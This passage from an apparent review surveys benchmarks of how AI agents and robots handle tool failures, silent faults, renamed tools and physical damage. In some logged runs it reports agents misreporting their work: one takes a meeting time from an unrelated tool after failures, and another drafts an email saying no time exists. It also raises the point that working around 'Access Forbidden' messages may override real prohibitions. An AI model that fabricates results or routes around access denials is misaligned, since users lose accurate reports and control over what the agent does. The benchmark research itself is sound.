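| Model | No fault | Open, temporary | Open, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
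| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |

GPT-5.5 solved 70.0% of the tasks when there was no fault and averaged 31.2% across the four faults, almost the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A temporary open fault hardly affected either model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score without faults but lost more than a third of its successes to a fault that a single retry would have fixed.

Silent faults were far more damaging, even when they were temporary. The agent could have fixed a temporary fault by calling the same tool again, but it first had to notice that something was wrong. Making a silent fault permanent hardly changed the scores, presumably because most agents had not noticed it when it was temporary.

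### Why one substitute was easier than none

Averaged over the models, results were best on tasks with one substitute, even though tasks with no alternative give the agent fewer choices to consider. For three of the models, the table shows success without a fault and then with a permanent open fault.

| Task structure | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 82% → 5% | 87% → 3% | 87% → 6% |
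| One substitute | 74% → 68% | 77% → 67% | 81% → 55% |
| Alternative sequences | 74% → 38% | 79% → 28% | 79% → 23% |
| Several branches | 49% → 28% | 60% → 32% | 61% → 24% |

When a tool fails permanently in a single-line task, which has no substitute tool, the agent can't finish the task. It passes the test only if it stops and reports the failure in the required way, which these models rarely did. When there is one substitute, the agent can pass by calling it. The two kinds of task therefore test different skills, and low scores on single-line tasks don't show that the models were bad at finding alternatives.

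Substitutes also helped with some temporary faults, where every task remained solvable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 36% of the single-line tasks and 57% of the tasks with one substitute, while GLM-5.1 solved 47% and 70%. On a single-line task, an agent has to call the same tool again to recover, but with a substitute it can finish without retrying. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained nothing from the substitute, solving 74% and 72%, perhaps because it was already likely to retry.

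The clearest evidence about backup routes comes from comparing tasks where the backup is a single substitute tool with tasks where it is another sequence of tools. Without a fault, the three models did about equally well on both. With a permanent open fault, they often handled a single replacement well but scored 30 to 39 points lower when they had to replace a whole sequence. Each score comes from only 100 tasks and has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, but the gap is large and appears in all three models.

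Agents score lower on tasks with several branches, but these tasks are also longer, and a separate fault can occur on each branch, so an agent may have to recover more than once. The scores therefore don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the branching itself.

### The gap between open and silent faults

Zhu and colleagues found that the recovery rate, averaged over the nine models, was about 37 percentage points lower for silent faults than for open ones. The gap was 54 points for temporary faults and 21 points for permanent ones. It was smaller for permanent faults because agents also struggled with the open ones, where their recovery rate was 38%, compared with 81% for temporary open faults.

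The prompt in these runs warned the agent about possible failures, so the gap remained even when agents had a reason to be suspicious. Under the standard prompt, the same calculation gives a gap of 49 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 42 for GLM-5.1 and 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Both prompts may have made silent faults harder to handle, because they require every fact to come from a tool call and forbid the agent to replace a tool's result with its own knowledge. If a tool gives the wrong time zone for Beijing, an agent that knows the right one might accept the tool's answer because of this rule, although it could also call the tool again or try another. The rule also forbids some reasonable workarounds, such as multiplying 80 by 0.90 without a tool in the currency task.

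Some of the permanent open faults are also ambiguous, with messages such as "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". ToolMaze treats these as obstacles, and an agent succeeds by using another tool if one exists. Outside a simulation, the same messages could be prohibitions, and an agent that stopped to ask the user might be behaving better than one that worked around them.

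### Where the results agree

The benchmarks give similar estimates of how much a lasting fault reduces success when another route exists. In *Hell or High Water*, models lost 37% to 45% of their successes. In PlanBench-XL, GPT-5.4 lost about 42% when a single route remained. In ToolMaze, excluding the single-line tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32% of its successes under permanent open faults, GLM-5.1 lost 41% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 54%. These figures are close partly by coincidence, since the tasks and faults differ and PlanBench-XL mixes open and silent failures.

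The averages combine easy and difficult backup routes, which produced very different results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 6 points in ToolMaze when it could use one substitute, and Qwen 2.5 lost little in *Hell or High Water* when it could see only the three relevant functions. These agents could act on an error message, but they did much worse when they had to search a large collection for the backup route or build it from several tools.

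The results conflict on whether longer backup routes are harder. *Hell or High Water* found that routes requiring two calls were not consistently harder than those requiring one, while PlanBench-XL and ToolMaze found large drops in performance on longer routes. One extra call may be too small a difference to matter, especially when the main problem is finding the right function.

PlanBench-XL and ToolMaze both found that silent failures are worse than open ones, using differently built tasks and mostly different models. *Hell or High Water* used only open errors, so it can't support or contradict this finding. The two newer studies tested much more recent models, so the weakness isn't limited to the older generation, though models released since then may do better.

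### What simulated tools leave out

A simulated backup usually fits the task perfectly. In *Hell or High Water*, both routes return the same data, and Zhu and colleagues grouped tools that do the same job. Outside simulations, alternatives are often less convenient. A second currency service, for example, might use a slightly different rate, require a new account or leave out some currencies, so the agent would have to decide whether the result was good enough.

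The simulated silent failures, on the other hand, often produce absurd values. A real exchange-rate service is more likely to return yesterday's rate than the word "tuna". Agents that miss an impossible value would probably miss a plausible one too, so the tests may underestimate the problem in this respect.

A temporary fault in ToolMaze disappears on the next call, whereas a real service may stay down for an hour, leaving the agent to decide whether to wait, do other work or switch tools. Real faults can also spread from one tool to others, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't include this.

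Most of the simulated tools only look things up, so a wrong call just wastes a turn. ToolMaze includes actions such as sending an email or booking a flight, but a mistaken or repeated action has no effect outside the simulation. These benchmarks also don't charge the agent for using an expensive backup. *CostBench*, a 2025 benchmark that shares some authors with PlanBench-XL, gives tools prices that can change during a run and tests whether agents can find the cheapest plan.

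Simulations can also make recovery harder than it would be in a real workplace. An employee whose payment system is down can phone a colleague, check an old invoice or ask the customer. An agent in PlanBench-XL can use only the tools that its search returns, so it can't try a sensible alternative that the designers didn't build.

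## Experiments with unannounced changes and unfamiliar tools

The agents in those benchmarks started each task afresh, so they had no long record of success with the tool that failed. Luchins's practised group had such a record with its water-jar method, and an agent builds one up when it handles many similar requests in one session. Some researchers have therefore let an agent rely on a tool for many turns before the tool stops working without notice. Others have given agents tools whose purpose they must discover, or familiar kinds of tools they must combine in a new way.

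### When a reliable group of tools stops working

Ye adapted the card sorting test by giving agents a long series of meeting requests. In a typical turn, a user asks for a 75-minute meeting between two colleagues on Tuesday morning. The agent has three groups of five tools for finding a free time. All fifteen take the same inputs and do the same job, but only one group works at any moment, and the others return a bare failure message. The tools' names and descriptions don't indicate which group works, so the agent has to learn this from the results.

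Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye splits the run into three copies with the same history. Group A returns in one copy, group C works for the first time in another, and group B keeps working in the control copy, which shows what the agent would have done without a change. After another 25 turns, Ye splits the two changed copies again in the same way, and these runs end after turn 90.

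Ye calls the changes silent because they are unannounced. But each failed call returns a failure message, so the failures are explicit, unlike the false values in ToolMaze.

The main measure is set-shifting accuracy:

Set-shifting accuracy = share of calls to the reliable group after the first change × share after the second change × …

If an agent sends 80% of its calls to the reliable group after the first change and 50% after the second, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The measure is strict. An agent that calls one tool from every group on every turn sends one third of its calls to the reliable group, so its accuracy after three changes is 1/27, or about 4%, even though one call works on every turn.

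Ye therefore also counts completed turns. The agent completes a turn if it calls at least one working tool, gathers the other information it needs, such as time zones, and takes no action the user hasn't asked for, such as sending an email. These are the results for turns 41 to 65, averaged over 16 runs of each model:

| Model | Turns completed when B keeps working | When A returns | When C works for the first time | Share of calls sent to C |
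|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 23% |

Every model did worst when it had to find a group that had never worked before. MiMo-V2.5, a model from Xiaomi, appeared to adapt almost perfectly when group A returned, probably because it had never really stopped using group A and so had little to change. In the control copy, where group B kept working, MiMo sent only 40% of its calls to group B.

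### Committing to one group or calling several

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent almost the same share of their calls to group C and had almost the same set-shifting accuracy (0.14 and 0.15), but GPT-5.5 completed more than twice as many turns. It called all three groups in about half of its turns, so one of the calls usually worked. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite called no working tool in 57% of its turns.

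DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to pick one group early in a run and stick with it. In some runs it sent nearly all its calls to the reliable group, and in others almost none. This was efficient when nothing changed, with 86% of its calls going to the working group, compared with 52% for GPT-5.5. After a change, however, the agent could keep calling a failing tool for the rest of the run.

GPT-5.5 was hedging by calling several groups even before anything went wrong. In the control copy, group B had already worked for 25 turns, and GPT-5.5 still sent almost half its calls to groups that kept failing. A tester who counts only completed turns could mistake this for adaptation. GPT-5.5 did adapt somewhat. When group C worked for a further 25 turns, the share of GPT-5.5's calls going there rose from 25% to 39%, and the share of turns in which it called all three groups fell from 51% to 29%. An agent that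 stayed with whatever had last worked would have switched to group C within a turn or two.

The hedging may also reflect uncertainty about what the groups were for. In a separate experiment with five groups of cloud-storage tools, Ye described the groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups every turn when they were presented as one service, and an average of 1.15 when they were presented as rivals. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also narrowed its choice when the groups were rivals, but it usually settled on one that didn't work.

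Whether hedging is sensible depends on what the extra calls do. Over 25 turns, an agent that calls one tool from each of three groups makes 75 calls. An agent that sticks with the last working group, and tries the other two only after a failure, needs at most 27 calls for the same turns. The extra calls hardly matter if they only look up free times in a calendar. But if three payment services all worked, an agent that called each of them would charge the customer three times.

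Ye is the study's only author, and the main results cover four models with 16 runs each. The 25 turns after a change aren't independent, since an agent that settles on the wrong group can fail all of them. Smaller follow-ups are consistent with the main results. In six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99% of turns after the change to group C, though only 34% of its calls went to that group. When group A returned, it received 97% of the model's calls. With a different harness and four runs per model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called no working tool in about three quarters of its turns after each change to a new group, while GPT-5.5 called at least one in every turn.

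### Noticing a failure without leaving the tool

An agent can notice a failure and still respond badly. In one logged run, MiMo had been making three calls a turn to tool groups A and B. When group C took over, the failures prompted MiMo to make eight calls, but all of them went to A and B, which it already knew. It then drafted an email saying that no time was available.

In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called two tools from group A, noted "All failed", and took a meeting time from the time-zone tool instead. It did much the same in all 25 turns. Ye's checker counts these turns as failures because the agent never called a working tool from the three groups. But in a different run, DeepSeek found the working tool and proposed the same time and room for the same request, so a user might not have noticed the difference.

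Ye also replaced the bare failure message with one that described the tool as temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's accuracy over three changes was 0.06 with the bare message and 0.05 with the clearer one, and DeepSeek's accuracy also barely changed. This suggests that missing information about the failure wasn't the main problem, although GPT-5.5 had only five runs with the new message and DeepSeek only four. The word "temporarily" may also have given the agents a reason to keep trying the same tool.

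Language models can do well when the task consists only of working out a changing rule. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gave ten models the card sorting test directly, along with tests of abstract reasoning and spatial memory. The rule changed after five correct matches in a row, and a harder version added the card's background colour as a fourth possible rule. The models could see all their earlier moves, so they had to reason about past feedback but didn't have to remember it.

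The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses the model needed to get five right in a row. A model that takes eight guesses scores 5/8, or 0.625, and it scores zero for a rule it never completes. Eleven people averaged 0.78 without a record of their earlier moves and 0.84 with one. The models did better on card sorting than on the other two tests, and the best models matched or exceeded the human range when the cards were described in text.

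The models did worse when they saw pictures of the cards. In this version, most of the weaker models' errors came after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or returned to a rule that the feedback had ruled out. Drifting away is not perseveration, because the model abandons a method that still works.

Card sorting may be easier than Ye's test because the model only has to find the rule, from three or four candidates. An agent scheduling a meeting also has to gather preferences, check rooms and write an email. The two studies tested different models, so their results can't show whether card sorting is easier. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between the harder text version of card sorting and a benchmark of switching between tasks in a conversation, but ten models are too few to show whether card sorting predicts flexibility in other tasks.

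### Tools with meaningless names

The scheduling agents knew what their tools did. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removed this information from 28 simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and checking network connections. A tool for reading files might be named "fn_32e7". The agent learns which inputs a tool needs only from the error it gets after calling the tool incorrectly. The words for success and failure are also random codes.

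In one task, the agent has to find a passcode. It guesses that one tool reads files, gets an error, and tries another. That tool returns a clue pointing to a stored system setting. The agent then finds a third tool that reads the setting, which contains the passcode. An episode has five tasks of up to 100 steps each, so the agent can use what it learned in one task to save time on the next.

Toh and colleagues ran 20 episodes in each of six conditions. In one, they reassigned the names of seven tools between tasks, so a name the agent had learned might run a different tool. In another, 15% of valid calls timed out at random. In a third, the agent had only ten actions to finish certain tasks after a triggering step. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent solved all five tasks.

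| Condition | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled names | 32% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Scrambled, and names change | 23% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Scrambled, with random timeouts | 26% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Scrambled, with ten-action limits | 19% | 70% | 80% | 5% |
| Scrambled, with all three | 3% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

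Most of the fall in the average came from removing the names, before anything changed. Six of the 15 models already completed no episodes by then, so the later conditions couldn't lower their scores. The strongest models handled any one difficulty fairly well but struggled with all three together. Counting only complete episodes understates how well they did in that combined condition, where Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes but solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks.

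Some of the low scores are also explained by agents giving up. GPT-5.4 ended all its failed episodes early, while Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always kept going until it ran out of steps. A higher score may therefore reflect more persistence as well as better reasoning about the tools.

An agent can't detect that a tool's name has changed until it calls the old name and gets an unexpected result. Some calls to outdated names are therefore unavoidable, but others show that the agent still assumes the old name works as before. Qwen 3.6 27B, for example, had learned which tool searched for files. After the names changed, the same name returned empty results. The model attributed these to the file name rather than the tool, reasoning that the file name might have a number at the end, and kept calling the old name with different search patterns.

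### Finding a tool that has moved

An agent can find a moved tool efficiently by what Toh and colleagues call cycle tracing. Suppose an agent has learned that P reads files, Q lists users and R tests a connection. It calls P to read a file, but P now tests the connection. The connection test used to be at R, so the agent infers that R now runs something else. It calls R and gets the list of users, which used to be at Q. It then calls Q and finds the file reader. Each result points to another name that has changed, so the agent never calls a name that still works as before.

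When seven tools change places in a cycle, cycle tracing needs at most six extra calls, while trying the other names at random would take about 14 on average. A task uses four tools, and at least one of them has moved about 71% of the time, so cycle tracing should add about 0.708 × 6 = 4.25 calls per task.

The agents used far more actions. After the first task, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 9.8 actions per task when the names stayed fixed and 28.7 when they changed, an increase of about 19. Claude Sonnet 5's average rose by about 21, from 16.4 to 36.9. The comparison with 4.25 is somewhat unfair because it assumes that the agent has already identified every tool. By the end of the first task, Gemini had successfully used only about 21 of the 28 tools, and Sonnet about 22.

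A more direct check is whether an agent that finds a changed name soon calls the next one in the chain. Gemini did so within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice, and Sonnet did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6%. Sonnet's gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to suggest that the model had found the method.

More reasoning helped the agents finish, but it didn't lead them to this shortcut. When the names changed, raising Gemini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its completion rate from 10% to 90%. At low effort, it gave up early in every episode it failed, so much of the gain came from continuing to search. Sonnet's completion rate rose from 60% to 100%, and it never gave up early at either level. With more reasoning, Sonnet made fewer calls to tools it had already tried, but it didn't follow the chain more often.

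Toh and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning leads to more exhaustive search at a higher cost, rather than better deduction. Their results support the conclusion about deduction better than the one about cost. When the names changed, Gemini used about 3,300 tokens (the small units of text a model produces) per solved task at every level of effort. Sonnet's figure fell from about 13,300 at low effort to 11,700 at high effort because it used fewer tokens on tasks it failed.

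An agent may find the right tool and still use it inefficiently. *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026) reports a pilot in which five models had 36 actions to open eight locked doors. Examining a door gives the key to a random door, so opening all eight this way takes about 30 actions on average. Examining doors also provides parts, and one of three possible pairs makes a machine that produces the right key for any door. A competent agent that builds the machine can finish in about 18 to 21 actions.

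Gemini 2.5 Pro built the machine in seven of its eight episodes but opened all the doors in only three. Claude Opus 4.8 built it in three episodes and opened all the doors in four. Every model that built the machine used it, but between 22% and 43% of the models' actions, such as opening a door that was already open, made no progress. Eight episodes each are too few to rank the models, but the pilot shows why testers should record discovery and completion separately.

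### Long chains of unfamiliar tools

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the tools stable and recognisable but made agents combine them in new ways. Each of its 270 tasks is a dependency graph of 5 to 25 tools and objects, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the second needs something from the first. The agent has to work through the graph to produce a final value that opens the exit of a fictional escape room.

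In one ten-node task, the agent removes hidden characters from text to get a password, uses the password to open a locked archive, and finds a map inside. It calculates the shortest route on the map and multiplies the route's length by a number from another tool. The product is used in further calculations. The agent has to keep track of many results and use each in the right place. The tools have names such as "zip_unzip_file", and their documentation often specifies which tool supplies an input, so the agent doesn't have to discover what each tool does, as it would in ScrambleToolBench.

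| Solver | 5 nodes | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 95% | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 83% | 80% | 71% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 83% | 70% | 53% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 83% | 83% | 60% | 13% |

As in PlanBench-XL, some decline is inevitable as tasks get longer. If the chance of failing at each node stayed the same, the success rate at 25 nodes would be the rate at 5 nodes raised to the fifth power. For Claude Opus 4.6 this gives 0.9⁵, or 59%, almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation predicts 84% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both did much worse. Each step seems to have become harder for them as the graph grew. People also did a little worse than the predicted 92%.

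Agents may fail larger tasks partly because they less often use earlier results correctly. Guo and colleagues checked in the logs whether an agent took a tool's inputs from the earlier results that were supposed to supply them. In tasks with five nodes, or parts, most models did so in 77% to 90% of calls. With 20 nodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 53% of calls, Claude Opus 4.6 in 48%, and weaker models in less than 20%. The agents increasingly guessed a value or used a result from the wrong tool. With 25 nodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved an average of 74% of the nodes, but it completed only 13% of the tasks.

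Each model attempted each task once, and there were only 30 tasks at the deepest level, so Claude Opus 4.6's 60% score there has a margin of error of about 18 points. The limit on actions may also have lowered some scores. A 20-node task needed about 37 tool calls, but Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 151. No tool failed or changed during a run, so AgentEscapeBench tests how well agents follow a long, unfamiliar sequence of steps rather than how well they recover from faults.

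### Partial information and changing conditions

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines several kinds of uncertainty in one game. An agent on a square grid has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, and up to 20% of those squares may appear incorrectly. Some moves fail at random, and some tiles have effects that the agent can learn only by trying them.

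Conditions also change during the game. Every 25 steps the "weather" can alter how reliable the agent's moves are and how much energy they use, and every 50 steps the agent may jump to another part of the grid. After 100 steps, its abilities can get worse. The agent can use energy to see farther or to reveal hidden squares.

| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
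| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka argue that the rankings change because different strategies suit different conditions. Among the top four models, chance could explain much of the change, since each score comes from 50 games and has a margin of error of up to 14 points. The main results also don't include matching games with all the difficulties switched off, so they don't show how much of the failure comes from uncertainty and how much from navigating the grid.

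The later changes probably had little effect on many of the successful games. On the smallest grid, the top four models took an average of 23 to 43 steps to win, so their typical win came before the first jump and long before the loss of ability at step 100. The changes were also partly announced, since the instructions warned that the world might change and the agent's log could record a shift in conditions. The game therefore tests how agents respond to change more than whether they notice it.

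When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested one difficulty at a time, more disruption sometimes improved the results. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game in which it jumped to a new place every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps reduced how much it had to explore. But each result comes from only five games, so a single win changes the score by 20 points.

### Habits that artificial tools reward

The scheduling and scrambled-name tests let a tester see whether an agent missed a change or noticed it and then responded badly. They do this by using tools that are simpler and safer than most real ones. Like most tools in the earlier benchmarks, the hidden tools in ScrambleToolBench only look up information. On a company's computer, an agent that tries every unlabelled command could do damage by deleting a file or sending a message.

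Real software changes also tend to leave more clues. A developer who updates a service may rename a function or alter its output, but is unlikely to reuse the name of a file-reading function for one that lists users. Toh and colleagues describe the missing names as a deliberate worst case. An agent that relies on names and documentation may do badly on this test and still cope with most updates. An agent that solves the test by exhaustive search may be slow when briefly reading the documentation would be enough.

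Penalizing each call would make some of these habits visible in the score. Klein-Seetharaman's limit of 36 actions is a simple version of this, and in the grid game, agents use up energy to get extra information. In Ye's test, a penalty for each call would distinguish an agent that switches groups after a failure from one that calls every group on every turn.

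## Experiments with damaged or under-equipped robots

A robot that chooses a coin to turn a screw still has to pick up the coin, fit it into the slot and turn it without letting it slip, whereas a software agent can use a tool as soon as it has chosen it. Researchers can then check whether the screw is tight or loose, while with written plans for household problems they have to judge whether the plan would have worked. The robot's body can also fail, and the robot gets no error message about a broken leg unless its designers fitted a sensor to detect the break.

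### A six-legged robot that loses a leg

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014; published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a way to recover from damage without finding out what was broken.

In preparation, a program tried millions of gaits on a simulated, intact robot and sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. Each of the six legs had five possible values, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 patterns. The program kept the fastest gait it found for each pattern, which gave a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

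When the damaged robot detects that it has slowed down, it picks a gait from the map, favouring those with a high or uncertain predicted speed. It tries the gait and measures its speed with a camera. It then corrects the prediction for that gait and similar ones, so one bad result can rule out a family of gaits that depend on the missing leg. The search stops when a gait reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait. If that best prediction has fallen to 0.22 metres per second, for example, a gait that reaches 0.20 ends the search.

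The table compares the gaits the robot found with a standard hand-designed gait. Each speed in the last column is the median of 40 runs.

| Damage | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The robot typically recovered in about 66 seconds, after eight trials. An eight-jointed robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin also recovered from 14 kinds of joint damage, usually in under 30 seconds.

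Outperforming the standard gait shows little, because that gait couldn't adapt at all. A similar search that adjusted the gait's 36 settings directly, without a map, is a more informative comparison, and it failed to find a working gait. The robot's fast recovery therefore came largely from the preparation. Its final gait was already in the map before it lost the leg, whereas a MacGyver problem requires discovering a new action.

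### Building a tool from spare parts

Other researchers tested intact robots that lacked the right tool. In *Tool Macgyvering* (2019), a robot had to build a hammer, a spoon and a spatula, each by joining two of four candidate parts with magnets. Only one arrangement worked for each tool. The robot ranked the arrangements by how closely they matched a reference tool and how well the parts would attach, then built and tested them in that order.

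A follow-up with the same main title, *Tool Macgyvering* (2020), let the robot choose between building a tool and using a single object as a substitute. A substitute's score is the sum of its shape and material scores, and a built tool also gets a score for how well its parts attach. *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction* describes shape scores from neural networks trained on 3D models of tools. Programmers had supplied the ways of joining parts, so the robot searched a fixed set of combinations.

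In *VLMgineer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a model that handles images and text to design a new tool and the motion for using it, then refined both in simulation. This is closer to engineering than to making do with what is available.

### What the language model does in RoboTool

*Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboTool, which uses GPT-4 to plan for a robotic arm and a four-legged robot. In one task, the four-legged robot has to get from one sofa to another. It receives a written description of the objects' positions and sizes and of its own limits, including that it can't cross a gap wider than 0.1 metres.

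GPT-4 works in four steps. It first looks for anything that might make the task impossible, and calculates that the first sofa ends at 0.75 metres and the second begins at 1.15, leaving a gap of 0.4 metres. It then plans to push a surfboard across the gap, rejecting a strip of cloth as too thin and small. Third, it calculates where the surfboard has to go. Fourth, it writes code that calls skills programmers had already written, such as walking, climbing and pushing an object to a given position. In the real tests, the four-legged robot also relied on printed markers on the objects to locate them.

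Xu and colleagues ran each task ten times in each setting.

| Task | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: pull a milk carton closer with a hammer | 90% | 70% |
| Arm: push a can onto paper with a stick, then pull the paper | 70% | 70% |
| Arm: join magnetic blocks into a stick to press a button | 80% | 80% |
| Four legs: bridge a gap with a surfboard | 100% | 70% |
| Four legs: climb a sofa using two boxes as steps | 100% | 80% |
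| Four legs: lift a heavy cube with a lever | 80% | 90% |
| Average | 87% | 77% |

The four-legged robot's scores in the simulation column come from people assessing the generated code. The plans for both sofa tasks passed every time, but the real robot failed some attempts, partly because it sometimes fell on the soft sofa. Perception errors also lowered the real scores.

In simulation, the average success rate fell to 42% without the first planning step and to 25% without the separate calculation step. When GPT-4 wrote the code directly, it succeeded in only 7% of runs. Without the first step, GPT-4 also tended to use tools even when the gap was small enough for the robot to walk across. A test in which every task requires a tool would not detect this unnecessary tool use.

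### Choosing a substitute that works

RoboTool's written descriptions included the objects' physical properties. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot could work out which properties matter. The robot could pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick, but when the stick was missing, it had to choose a replacement from seven objects, including a selfie stick, a walking cane and two crowbars.

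GPT-5.2 suggests properties that might matter, such as the length of the hockey stick's shaft. Software then makes altered copies of the stick, and a simulated robot tries each one. If the robot fails with short copies but succeeds when only the blade width changes, length matters but blade width doesn't. The system then looks for an object whose important properties fall within the range that worked. It estimates weight by having the real robot lift the object.

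Akbulut and colleagues tried every object with the real robot to find out which were suitable. If two objects are suitable, a system's score is the fraction of them that appear in its first two choices.

| Task | Their system | GPT-5.2 shown a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a puck | 90% | 20% |
| Scoop up sweets | 40% | 0% |
| Step onto an object to reach a shelf | 67% | 0% |

The scores suggest that two of the seven pulling tools were suitable, in which case random choices would have averaged about 29%. GPT-5.2 did no better than chance, perhaps because it favoured tools that looked right, such as crowbars that were too heavy for the arm. It was at a disadvantage because photographs don't show weight, but it scored only 15% on the pulling task even when it also received 3D models of the objects.

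The simulation was also wrong about two of the 24 objects across the three tasks, a toy shoe that bent and a metal spoon whose weight was unevenly distributed.

### SAIL-ON and surprises that the builders didn't choose

The researchers in these robot experiments chose the damage and the objects themselves, so they could adjust their systems to those choices. In SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme on AI in changing conditions (DARPA, 2019), one group built an agent and a different group changed its world without telling the builders how. The programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020).

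Most published tests used games and simulated worlds rather than physical robots. In Monopoly, the agent first played under the normal rules. The evaluators then made a change, such as raising rents, moving properties or adding a new class of property. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists eight levels at which a SAIL-ON novelty could occur, from a new object to a new rule, goal or event, each with easy, medium and hard versions. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) explains that the evaluators kept the program that generated the novelties secret but periodically released a few past examples to help the builders.

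The agent had to send a signal when it was confident that something had changed. This let the evaluators score detection separately from adaptation. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives the two measures for Monopoly:

Detection accuracy = trials with a correct signal and no earlier false alarm ÷ all trials

Reaction performance = agent's win rate after the change ÷ a baseline agent's win rate before it

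Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games before the change and 60% after it, while the baseline agent wins 50% before the change. The agent's reaction performance is 60/50 = 1.2, which looks excellent even though the agent lost a third of its wins. To interpret the score, readers therefore also need the agent's own earlier win rate, which the evaluators recorded.

How quickly an agent detects and adapts to a change also matters. *NovPhy* counts how many tasks an agent attempts before it reports the change. *NovelGym* (2024), another simulated test world, separately measures the immediate drop in success, the time the agent takes to adapt, and the level of success it finally reaches. The drop reflects the agent's robustness, and the other two measures reflect its resilience.

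Separate scores would also identify agents like those in Ye's scheduling test that noticed a failure but kept calling the same tools. SAIL-ON's secrecy made its tests fairer but the results harder to learn from. The Monopoly team knew only the broad classes of novelty its agent had faced, so it couldn't tell exactly which changes had caused trouble.

### General robot models when their surroundings change

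Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robotic arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with success rates above 90% fell sharply when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. On one group of tasks where objects were moved, π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded 38% of the time, while two older models never succeeded.

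Other changes reveal less. If a bowl changes colour but stays in the same place, a model can succeed by repeating the movement it learned in training, so *RageVLA* (2026) separates these cases. Its model averaged 65% across all types of change in LIBERO-PRO, compared with at most 25% for the three earlier models with complete results, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

The type of change also explains why a model can look robust on one test and fragile on another. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 93% of the time with a new background but only 32% when the robot started in a different position. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reported that another model, π0.5, averaged 85.7% on the same test. But *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which changes only the robot's set-up, such as where its cameras are, found that eight models that had succeeded in at least 93% of the standard tasks averaged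 77% with moderate changes and 51% with the most severe ones.

Experiments with damaged or under-equipped robots mainly test robustness. The robot can usually still do the task in the same way if it adjusts its movements, so a failure doesn't show that it couldn't find another method.

### Locked and stiff joints

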